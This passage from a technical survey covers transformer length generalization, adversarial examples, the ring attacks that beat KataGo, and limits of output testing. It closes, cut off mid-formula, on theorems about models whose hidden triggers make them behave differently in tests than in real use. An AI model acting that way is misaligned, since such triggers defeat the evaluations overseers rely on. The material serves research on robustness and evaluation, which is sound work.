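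Finding the right position in a long input was still difficult in 2026. In an experiment in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026), small transformers learned to copy strings of 0s and 1s up to length 100. With the standard ways of encoding position, neither one-layer nor twelve-layer networks copied longer strings reliably. A two-dimensional encoding worked substantially better.

### Shortcuts instead of step-by-step calculation

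Flip-flop memory and parity are both automata, machines that read one symbol at a time and move between a fixed set of states. For parity, the states are "odd so far" and "even so far". A transformer that gives its answer in a single pass has too few layers to update the state once for every symbol of a long string. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) found that transformers could still learn to predict the states of many automata through shallow shortcuts that process the whole string in parallel.

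These shortcuts worked on inputs like the training data, but their accuracy fell sharply as the test inputs became less like that data. This can happen even when the inputs aren't longer. In random strings of 100 symbols, the number of ones is almost always between 35 and 65, so a network could get nearly perfect accuracy on parity by learning which of those 31 counts are odd. It would have no basis for answering when a string contains 80 ones. The step-by-step method would still work on that string because it doesn't depend on the total count.

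The training data can affect which kind of solution a neural network learns. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) studied the task of deciding whether a path connects two points in a network of links, and proved that transformers learn an algorithm for it only from suitable training data.

### How long training inputs must be

If failures come from training on short inputs, longer training inputs should help models achieve length generalization, which means staying correct on inputs longer than those seen in training. Researchers have recently begun to calculate how long the training inputs need to be. In an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters learned to add 15-digit numbers but could not add 20-digit ones. After training on 30-digit numbers, however, models could add 60-digit ones.

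In *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) give a guarantee for idealized transformers with one or two layers. They compare the trained network with a correct one. For any long string, they construct a short string on which both networks behave almost as they do on the long one. If the networks agree on all short strings, they must therefore nearly agree on the long one. In the simplest case, the output depends only on the proportions of different tokens, and a short string can have almost the same proportions as a long one.

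For one layer, the sufficient training length is, up to a constant factor, the larger of two quantities. One grows polynomially with the size of the weights, the size of the vocabulary and the accuracy required. The other is 2^(p/g), where p is the number of bits of precision and g is the smallest gap between the highest attention score and any lower one. With 8 bits, this is 16 for a gap of 2 and 65,536 for a gap of 0.5. The idealized network multiplies its scores by log n, where n is the input length, as Chiang and Cholak proposed, so it rounds all the lower attention weights to zero when the input is longer than 2^(p/g).

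Izzo and colleagues don't know whether small gaps really require such long training inputs or whether the requirement is a product of their proof. Their experiments used tasks with continuous answers, such as averaging every fifth symbol. As inputs got longer, the error levelled off, and it did so at a lower value after training on longer strings.

No such formula can exist for transformers in general. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* using C-RASP, a small programming language for counting and comparing symbols that is equivalent to one idealized kind of transformer. A two-layer C-RASP program can check whether the numbers of different letters in a string solve a polynomial equation. For x · y = z, the program accepts a string only if the number of z's equals the number of x's times the number of y's.

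The program accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution in whole numbers, but the shortest string it accepts may be extremely long. If there were a computable formula for the necessary training length, a computer could check every string up to that length and so decide whether any given equation has a solution. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can do this.

The result depends on precision that grows with input length. For networks with fixed precision, like those that run on real computers, Yang and colleagues prove that a training length exponential in program size is always sufficient and sometimes necessary. Both results concern the worst case among all programs of a given size, so an individual task may need a much shorter training length.

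Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, also take the number of training examples into account. They study fixed-precision transformers without positional information. As such a network and the correct one read the same string, the pair moves through at most C stages and never returns to an earlier one. If the two ever disagree, they therefore disagree on some string of at most C symbols.

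A random string of that length may be very unlikely to reveal it. In the worst case, only one particular symbol leads from each stage to the next. If there are two symbols and C is 15, a random string of 15 symbols has a 1 in 32,768 chance of passing through every stage. A string of 30 symbols has a 57% chance, because it needs only 15 of the right symbols along the way. Doubling the length makes each example almost 19,000 times as likely to be informative. Lengthening the string further has little effect, since the probability can't rise above 100%. The experiments by Henry and colleagues support the prediction that a network can learn more from a few long strings than from many short ones with the same total number of tokens.

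### Why written steps help

A model can also avoid a long internal calculation by writing out intermediate results. Each result then has to become a token, which removes small errors as rounding did in the toy adder. Suppose a calculation has 100 steps, each of which adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 to a whole number. Without rounding along the way, the total error has a standard deviation of 1, and the final result rounds correctly only 38% of the time. If the model rounds after every step, a step is wrong only when its own error exceeds 0.5, or five standard deviations, so all 100 steps are right more than 99.99% of the time.

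Raju and Netrapalli describe this as error correction and think it explains why models can be perfect on short tasks. They see it as an advantage over proposed models that reason by passing internal states from one step to the next without choosing tokens. Those states can carry more information, but small errors remain in them.

Accuracy can fall with length even when a model writes out its work. If an error crosses the threshold, the wrong token becomes part of the input for every later step. Each written token also adds a position that attention has to search, so the model may write every digit correctly and still read the wrong one later.

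The form of the written steps can make them easier for the network to read. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* had the network write down the state after each symbol and biased its attention towards recent positions. Each step then needed only the previous state and the next symbol. The network learned the step-by-step solution, which stayed accurate when the test inputs changed but was slower than processing the whole string at once.

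Raju and Netrapalli achieved something similar with a prompt. They told Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn both numbers in a multiplication into polynomials, so that 34 became 3x + 4, and to label every coefficient with its power of x. The labels make it easier to find the right digit. According to the fitted formula, the typical error reached the threshold at about 16 digits instead of 7, and Flash did better than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro with the ordinary prompt.

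Writing out steps sometimes makes a model less accurate. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models to decide whether statements in logic were true. Some models wrote a proof before answering, while others answered immediately. They trained all the models on statements with proofs of median length or shorter, then tested them on statements with longer proofs. Writing proofs generally helped on varied statements with fairly short proofs. But the models that answered immediately did better, by up to 50 percentage points, on a narrow set of statements with very long proofs, based on the pigeonhole principle (five pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only four).

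On these long problems, the models that wrote proofs often didn't finish, which was a serious weakness. The result may not apply to today's large reasoning models, because Tong and colleagues trained much smaller models to imitate ready-made proofs instead of letting them develop their own way of reasoning. The scores also counted only the final answer. When Tong and colleagues checked the proofs with the proof checker Lean, they found that some correct answers followed invalid proofs.

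## Inputs chosen to make a model fail

On long inputs, small errors can add up to a wrong answer because there are so many of them. Someone who chooses the input can cause a wrong answer at any length by making the errors all go in the same direction. An adversarial example is an input searched for or constructed to make a model fail. A model that answers correctly on millions of random inputs can still fail on nearly every adversarial one.

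### Random changes and chosen changes

Suppose a model chooses between two labels for a picture with 10,000 pixels. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight of +1 or −1, and the sum of the results is the margin of the correct label. Someone then changes the brightness of every pixel by 0.01, raising some and lowering others.

If the person chooses the direction for each pixel by coin toss, most of the changes cancel, and the margin typically moves by 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. If they instead lower every pixel with a positive weight and raise every pixel with a negative one, every change reduces the margin, which falls by 0.01 × 10,000 = 100.

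The chosen changes overturn an answer with a margin of 50, but coin tosses almost certainly won't, because more than 7,500 of the 10,000 changes have to go in the harmful direction. Coin tosses usually produce between 4,900 and 5,100 harmful changes, and the chance of more than 7,500 is below 1 in 10⁵⁰⁰. A tester who tried a million random sets of changes would see margins between about 45 and 55 and no wrong answers, even though chosen changes of just over 0.005 per pixel would be enough to produce one.

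The gap between the typical case and the worst case widens as inputs get larger, as it did with the multiplication library that passed 20 hours of random tests.

A tester can find the harmful directions without trying every combination. In the weighted sum, the signs of the weights give them. In a neural network, one calculation gives how much a tiny change in each pixel would raise or lower the score. A tester can also use knowledge of the task to choose inputs, such as sums with long runs of nines.

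### Why tiny changes fool image classifiers

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that image classifiers behave much like a weighted sum of pixel values. Engineers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, so many tiny changes to the input can add up to a large change in the output. Goodfellow and his colleagues tested this by calculating how the classifier's error varied with each pixel, then moving every pixel by the same amount in the direction that increased the error.

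"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested models on pictures of handwritten digits, with each pixel changed by a quarter of the brightness range in a direction chosen to make the model fail. The digits were still readable. The error rate of a linear model that told 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network's error rate rose from about 1% to 89.4%, and its average confidence in the wrong answers was 97.6%. Training the network on random noise of the same size left its error rate on the altered pictures between 86% and 91%. Training it on pictures altered to make it fail reduced the rate to 17.9%.

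The success of a single straight step suggests that the networks are close to linear, but they aren't exactly linear. Many networks are made of linear pieces joined together, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a picture and its adversarial version usually lie on different pieces. The line between them also crossed more pieces than a line in a random direction did. The paper treats these results as a refutation of the linear explanation. They do refute the strict version, but the output can still change at a nearly steady rate along a line that crosses many pieces with similar slopes.

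Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks were "not learning the true underlying concepts" behind the labels. On this view, the networks use a flawed, rough rule that works on ordinary pictures because the noise in those pictures rarely lines up with the weights.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, disagreed. They call a pattern in a picture useful if it is correlated with the right label, and robust if it remains correlated after the worst change an attacker may make. A faint texture that is more common in pictures of cats could be useful without being robust. A network trained only for accuracy has no reason to prefer ears to such a texture. They tested this with a relabelling experiment:

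1. Take a picture of, say, a dog and change it slightly so that an ordinary network classifies it as a cat.
2. Label the changed picture "cat", although a person still sees a dog.
3. Do the same for the whole training set, with various classes, and train a new network on the result.
4. Test the new network on unchanged pictures with their correct labels.

The new network had good accuracy even though every picture it learned from looked mislabelled. In one version, all the pictures in a class had the same wrong label, such as "cat" for every dog. A network that had learned from the visible shapes would have called real dogs cats, so the useful information must have come from the tiny changes.

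If this is right, the network works differently from people because it uses patterns in the data that they can't see but that do predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues therefore call adversarial vulnerability a "human-centric phenomenon".

But they don't claim that all adversarial examples arise this way. Nakkiran had constructed some from which a new network can't learn anything useful about ordinary pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning flaws in one particular trained network.

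A more recent explanation concerns how networks store what they detect. A layer can represent each feature, such as "has fur", as a direction in its list of internal values. If it has more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles, an arrangement called superposition. When the network reads feature j, it then gets

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over the other features i

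Here aᵢ is the strength of feature i, vᵢ is its direction, and vᵢ · vⱼ measures the overlap between two directions. The sum is interference. Suppose a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others, and readings below 0.5 have no effect. An ordinary picture with three of the others at full strength (1.0) produces a false reading of 0.3, which is below that cutoff. An attacker who activates all 50 at a strength of 0.2 produces a false reading of 1.0.

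In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this on small networks that had to represent many classes in few dimensions. They used the overlaps to calculate the most damaging change to an input, then compared it with the changes that a standard attack found. The similarity was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction, while random directions scored 0. When the networks had one dimension per class, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

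The experiments also suggest that an attack on one network often works on another because the two networks arrange their features similarly. Attacks transferred in 98% of cases when the training data forced separately trained networks into nearly the same arrangement, and in 5% when the data left the arrangement free.

The evidence from real image classifiers is weaker. When Stevinson and colleagues squeezed ten classes of pictures into two dimensions, the overlaps predicted the attacks' side effects on other classes well, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. The two-dimensional network classified 58.7% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one, so the explanation worked best on the much less accurate network. A common training setting that discourages large weights compressed the classes similarly without an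 explicit bottleneck. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't necessary for it.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, think superposition might be the main cause of adversarial examples. In toy networks with 100 features and 20 internal units, more superposition generally meant more vulnerability, and training on adversarial examples reduced the superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only whether adversarial training reduces superposition, and only indirectly. The more robust versions were easier to break down into separate features, which suggests less superposition.

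They also propose an explanation for the relabelling result. If an attack activates interfering combinations of useful features, a new network could learn something real from them. The result is therefore consistent with fragile patterns in the data, interference in the network, or both.

Interference would be a flaw in the mechanism, because the network registers a feature that isn't there. It is also an approximation that happens to be harmless as long as few features are active at once.

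### Beating KataGo by playing badly

It is debatable whether a pattern typical of cats but invisible to people is a reason to label an image "cat". In Go, by contrast, the rules clearly determine who has won. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty.

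KataGo, a free program that plays Go far better than any human, combines a neural network with a search. The network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the search uses both to explore how the game might continue. The amount of search per move is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions explored. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could place stones or pass like any player. It had no access to KataGo's weights, but it could feed positions to KataGo's network and use the outputs to plan its moves.

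The first attacker used a quirk of the scoring rules. It induced KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. A rule against early passing stopped this completely. Wang and colleagues then repeated the training against the patched program, and the new attacker learned a different strategy.

The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate often collapses just one move before the capture, so someone monitoring KataGo's confidence would not have noticed the problem in time.

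This attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% of games when it used 4,096 visits, which makes it much stronger than the best humans. Against the unpatched version, the attacker won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer. More search helps KataGo, but the website *Adversarial policies in Go* lists games with positions where it still missed the right move after a billion visits.

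The attacker loses to human amateurs at Go, and its training took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges one kind of position.

Other programs misjudge such positions too. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Both programs are superhuman, so an amateur-level player like the attacker should almost never beat them.

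Humans can also learn the strategy. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. Other players have since used ring attacks against several leading programs.

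### What the network may be counting

In the online discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested an explanation for the failure. KataGo's network was convolutional, so in each layer information mostly moved only between neighbouring points. The network could count the liberties of a large group by having each stone pass a running total to its neighbours, which add their own liberties and pass it on.

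This works for a group shaped like a line or a tree. If a line of 20 stones has six liberties, the total that reaches the far end is six. But if the ends join to form a ring, the total can go round again and reach 12 on the second lap. The network would then treat a ring that is about to be captured as safe. To avoid this, it would have to track which liberties it had already counted, which is harder to learn.

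Wu estimates that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than one game in 1,000. The simple method would therefore be right in over 99.9% of games, and training would give the network little reason to learn a better one. (Small rings are common, and a few layers can recognise them directly.)

The best evidence for this account comes from edited positions. When Wu broke the ring but kept the other important features, including the surrounded group inside, the misjudgement disappeared. Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations on two positions that were identical except for one stone that completed the ring. The activations were similar up to layer 25, then differed sharply in a few parts of layer 26. Training on ring positions changed the same parts.

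These results show that the ring matters and roughly where the network's response to it appears, but not that the network counts liberties twice. Wu was a little over 70% confident in the general explanation, and nobody has traced the counting step by step.

### Attempts to fix KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon stopped winning. In one test against a network from May 2023, it lost all 50 games at just 32 visits. But after more training against the improved networks, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits using a slightly different ring.

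In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined later versions of this defence and tried two others. In one, they trained KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which attention can move information directly between distant points.

New attackers beat all of them. The rates for December 2023 come from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a plainer account of the same research:

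| Defended network | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers trained some attackers more than others. All these attackers used rings, varying the size of the ring or the group inside it. A person who knows how to defend against one variation can easily handle the others, but the networks had to learn many of them separately.

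Another attacker found a new weakness in the December 2023 network. It got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repetition stopped KataGo from recapturing. This attacker won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, but won less often when KataGo searched more.

The transformer's defeat counts against part of Wu's explanation. If passing totals from neighbour to neighbour were the whole problem, a network that doesn't depend on it should have done better. The scarcity of rings in the training games is still a plausible cause, since the transformer also learned by playing itself, and an opponent with the same weakness is unlikely to exploit it.

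*Search-contempt* (2025) describes a similar problem in chess, where the usual search avoids tricky positions that the network misjudges, so they don't enter the training data. It proposes a search that seeks out these positions. Tseng and colleagues also think that training against a much larger variety of attacks might work, but in their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as the defence.

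The official KataGo project released its first transformer models in July 2026 and began switching its training games to them in August. The new models are stronger than the older ones, but the earlier transformer's results give no reason to expect that the new design alone removes the weakness.

Also in August 2026, the former world champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people could now beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing chaotic, foolish-looking moves, even after giving the program nine stones. The Chinese news report of his claim, 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), doesn't identify the program versions, so it's weak evidence about the newest models.

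### Do unnatural inputs matter?

Few KataGo users will face a ring attack. Even if KataGo lost every game with a large, vulnerable ring, Wu's estimate implies that its win rate in ordinary games would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points. Professionals and amateurs had used the program since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw. The usual tests of playing strength, unlike the attacker's 97% win rate at normal settings, are a good guide for an ordinary player who wants a strong opponent.

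How often an input occurs by chance doesn't matter when somebody has a reason to choose it. Pelrine needed only legal moves and some practice to raise the rate of a failure from fewer than one game in 1,000 to more than nine in ten.

Adversarial images are even less natural, since random noise would practically never produce one. But if Ilyas and colleagues are right, the fragile patterns that an attacker changes also help the network classify ordinary images correctly. A new camera or a different compression method might remove some of those patterns and reduce accuracy without any attacker.

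Rare inputs can also reveal what a model has learned. One misjudged ring is enough to show that KataGo's network has no generally correct way to judge whether a group is safe, which millions of ordinary games without such a ring couldn't have shown.

### When a search finds nothing

For the weighted sum, a failed attack can prove that an answer is safe. Changes of up to 0.01 per pixel lower the margin by at most 100, so they can't change an answer with a margin of 150. For a network, the worst change is usually unknown, and an attack may fail only because the search was poor.

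A search that follows slopes can fail where the slope is zero. A unit that is switched off often has a slope of zero, so a tiny change appears to do nothing even when a larger one would switch the unit on. Gorton and Lewis added a little noise before calculating slopes in their toy networks to reduce this problem.

Several failed searches in the Go experiments would have misled anyone who relied on them. In the nine rounds of training, the attackers from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against the networks they were trained to beat, so those networks looked robust, but the final attacker beat all of them. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had got stuck on strategies that no small change would improve.

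Two attackers also had very different results against the network from the ninth round. One won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and then stopped improving. The other won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits. A user who had tested only with the first attacker might have thought that a few thousand visits made KataGo safe.

A search for one weakness can also miss another. After the patch against early passing, the first attacker lost all 1,000 games it played against KataGo. But KataGo had the weakness with rings throughout, and the next attacker used it to win nearly every game.

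A failed search provides some evidence, because it shows that one method with a certain amount of computing power didn't find a failure. This evidence is stronger if the same method has broken similar systems. Ruling out failures for all changes within a given range requires a proof, such as a certified distance to the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes.

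## What a test of outputs can and cannot establish

Without a proof, a tester has to judge a model by the tests it has passed, and these can miss errors in two ways. The model may fail only on inputs too rare to turn up in the tests, or it may follow a wrong rule that gives the right answer on every kind of input tested. More tests of the same kind would help with the first problem but not the second.

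### Rare failures

Suppose a model gets a share p of all inputs wrong and a tester draws N inputs at random. The chance that all N answers are right is (1 − p)ᴺ, or roughly e^(−pN), which drops to 5% when pN reaches about 3. After N random tests without an error, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 correct answers, the error rate could still be 0.03%, or 300 wrong answers a day for a service that gets a million questions daily.

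The same calculation gives the number of tests needed to find a fault. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates that 2,996 random tests are enough for a 95% chance of hitting a fault that affects one input in 1,000, and 4,606 are enough for a 99% chance.

Some cases in long addition are much rarer than this. A model that looked six columns ahead would have to guess a carry only if the digits in each of those six columns added up to 9. Each column has a one in ten chance of doing so, so a run of six next to any given position occurs in about one random sum in a million. A test set of 10,000 random sums has only a 1% chance of including such a case. Even if runs of six anywhere in 20-digit sums are counted, about 87% of such test sets contain none.

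A tester who knows how carries work can write the case down directly. The sum 14,444,442 + 25,555,555 is 39,999,997, and changing the last digit of the first number from 2 to 7 makes it 40,000,002. The first digit of the answer changes from 3 to 4, so it depends on the last digits of the two numbers, seven places away.

Intel's Pentium processor had a comparably rare fault in 1994. The processor worked out quotients digit by digit, looking up each digit in a table, and five entries that should have been 2 were 0. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Thomas Nicely, a mathematician, noticed the fault while adding up reciprocals of prime numbers. Intel estimated that one in nine billion random divisions would come out wrong. By the rule of three, a tester would have needed 27 billion random divisions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. Tim Coe and Ping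 Tak Peter Tang later proved that the fault can appear only if the divisor has six 1s in a row at certain places in its binary form.

The rule of three holds only for the distribution the tester sampled, and the choice of distribution was part of the Pentium dispute. Intel calculated that a typical spreadsheet user would meet an error once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold computers with the chip, estimated as often as once every 24 days. IBM assumed many more divisions per day, but it also argued that the numbers likely to trigger the error are more common in real spreadsheets than in random data.

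### Different rules with the same score

More tests from the same source can't reveal a wrong rule if something about that source makes the rule give correct answers. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compares two image classifiers that both did very well on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. For each decision, a heatmap divides the classifier's score among the picture's pixels.

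To recognize horses in pictures, a neural network relied on the horse and rider, while an older type of model relied mainly on a source tag in the lower left corner, which about a fifth of the horse pictures had. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older model's answer changed from "car" to "horse". The test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures and had the same tags, so relying on the tag would still have raised the model's score on a larger test set from that collection.

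The neural network also had a flaw. It recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that software had added to make the pictures square, which was usually plain blue for aeroplanes. The researchers missed this when they looked through the heatmaps by hand, and found it only when a program grouped similar heatmaps.

Models with the same design and training data can score almost equally on one test and very differently on another. In 2019, Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in random details of the training, such as the order of the examples. They all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences. But on questions that swapped subject and object, such as whether "the lawyer visited the doctor" follows from "the doctor visited the lawyer", their accuracy ranged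 from 0% to 66%.

Many different models do equally well in training and on the test, and which one the developers get depends on chance. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues named this general problem underspecification in 2020 and found it in image recognition, medical imaging and language processing. It also occurs among 270 small bracket-checking networks with equal test scores.

Exams for people face the same difficulty but need only a few questions, because people tend to misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that such exams are invalid for a model that can misunderstand the concept in ways no person would. A model that scores 95% will still get about 95% of further questions from the same source right, but the score doesn't justify concluding that it understands the concept, as people would conclude about a student.

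### Routes through Manhattan

In the most closely examined example, from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to give directions in Manhattan. The training data were taxi routes, each written as a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north, east, south-west". One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third from random walks. All three chose a legal turn nearly 100% of the time, and 96% to 99% of their complete routes were valid.

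Legal turns are weak evidence that a model encodes the map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of Connect Four in which two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it has no information about the board.

Testing longer continuations reveals more. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are possible after both. The model trained on random routes was consistent with this only about half the time, and the other two were at most 10% of the time.

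The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by the random-route model's directions. The result had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. Correct routes with random mistakes added at the model's error rate gave a map much closer to the real one, so random mistakes alone do not explain the flaws in the model's map.

Then they forced the models to take detours, replacing some of the chosen turns with random legal ones. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid:

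| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The random-route model probably did come close to recovering the street map, although Vafa and colleagues concluded that none of the models had. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) could read the current intersection from the model's activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of all intersections. They also edited the model's internal representation of its position to a different intersection next to the destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the model then usually took the correct turn from the new position.

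According to Beckmann and colleagues, this model represents the map well but sometimes fails to track its position on it. It stores more than 4,500 intersections in superposition, mostly within 244 dimensions. The signal for the true position gets weaker late in a long journey when the destination is still far away, which hardly ever happens in the training data. Interference can then make the signal for another intersection stronger.

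Many of these slips never affect the output. Intersections with the same legal turns have similar representations, so the model mostly confuses places where the same turns are allowed. Its next turn is then legal even though it has mistaken one intersection for another, and it can use its record of earlier positions to recover the correct one. A test of single turns can't detect this coincidental correctness.

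The evidence for this explanation is strong but doesn't cover every failure. When the researchers kept reinforcing the signal for the true position, the share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. When detours were frequent and deliberately unhelpful, the same reinforcement raised the success rate only from 63.1% to 71.9%.

The original conclusion is better supported for the two models trained on shortest routes, in which Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% and 17.1% of the intersections that reliably. So one of three models with almost the same score for legal turns had a good map, and the other two had poor ones. The detours distinguished the model with the good map from the other two, but they could not show whether a model failed because its map was poor or because it sometimes used a good map incorrectly. A developer would need to know which, because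 the remedies differ.

An internal improvement can also barely change the outputs. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) describes training a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. Beckmann and colleagues compared two smaller taxi models, one trained this way and one trained the usual way. A probe could recover 94.8% of streets with the new method and 81.9% with the usual one, but success under detours was nearly the same, at 78.5% and 77.5%.

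In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer that predicted planetary orbits almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it further to predict the force of gravity on each planet. The formulas that best described its force predictions were nonsense, and each sample of solar systems produced a different formula.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to design choices. The original model treated each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated tokens, so it had to learn which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training to make the model more stable. When the network could use a long history of the planet's positions, it fitted an ellipse to them and continued the curve, as Johannes Kepler might have done. When it could use only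 the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of the force, as in Newton's theory. Both methods can predict an orbit accurately, but only the second would help much with a question about forces.

### Better tests of outputs

Testers found several of these flaws by choosing better inputs rather than by looking inside the model. One way to choose them is to test boundary cases, which are inputs just on either side of a point where the correct procedure changes its answer, such as where a carry appears. The pair of sums ending in 2 and 7 does this for a long carry. But a wrong rule may have boundaries that the correct procedure lacks. The rules of Go treat a ring of stones like any other group, so nothing in them suggested testing KataGo on rings.

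Counterfactual variants are pairs of inputs that differ in one detail. Removing a source tag should leave the answer unchanged, while swapping subject and object should often change it. Such pairs can show what a model relies on, and when the answer should stay the same, the tester doesn't need to know the right answer. But somebody has to think of the detail to vary, so a tester who suspected the source tags would still have missed the blue padding.

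Testers can also compare which inputs two models get wrong. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measure this with a quantity called error consistency:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of inputs on which the two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. Suppose two models each get 900 of 1,000 problems right. By chance, they would agree in this sense on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the problems. If 60 of their 100 errors are on the same problems, they agree on 92%, and κ is 0.10/0.18, or 0.56. If they share only 10 errors, κ is 0.

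Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 standard image classifiers. The classifiers' errors were more consistent with one another than people's were. Error consistency between classifiers and people was close to zero on line drawings and on pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. The classifiers probably used a different strategy from people, which accuracy alone would not have revealed.

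A high κ doesn't prove that two models use the same strategy, because two programs can sort a list in different ways and always give the same output. For some networks, consistent errors aren't necessary for a shared strategy either, although Geirhos and colleagues treat them as necessary. Two networks that add by the Pizza method at different frequencies have their narrowest margins on different pairs of numbers, so they could share an algorithm and make different mistakes. κ is also undefined for two models with perfect scores, because c_exp is 1 and the formula gives zero divided by zero.

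When there are few enough inputs, as in modular addition with small numbers, the tester can try them all, which removes both limits on testing for correctness. Testing the million pairs of numbers from 0 to 999 is manageable, but testing all pairs of ten-digit numbers would take over 2,500 years at a billion answers a second. For a language model, the wording is also part of the input, and Llama-3-8B's accuracy varied with it, so a complete test in one format doesn't establish that the model is correct in others.

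### Theorems about hidden triggers

Two papers from February 2026 prove limits on what any behavioural evaluation can establish. Both are about models that behave differently in tests than in use, whether by design or because the inputs differ.

Srivastava imagines a safe model and an unsafe one that give identical outputs except on certain trigger inputs. Triggers make up at most a share ε of the test inputs but at least a share δ of the inputs in real use. The tester wants to estimate the model's average loss in use, where loss measures harm on a scale from 0 to 1 and a trigger raises it by L. If the tester draws m random test inputs, then for at least one of the two models the estimate will be off by an average of at least

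(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

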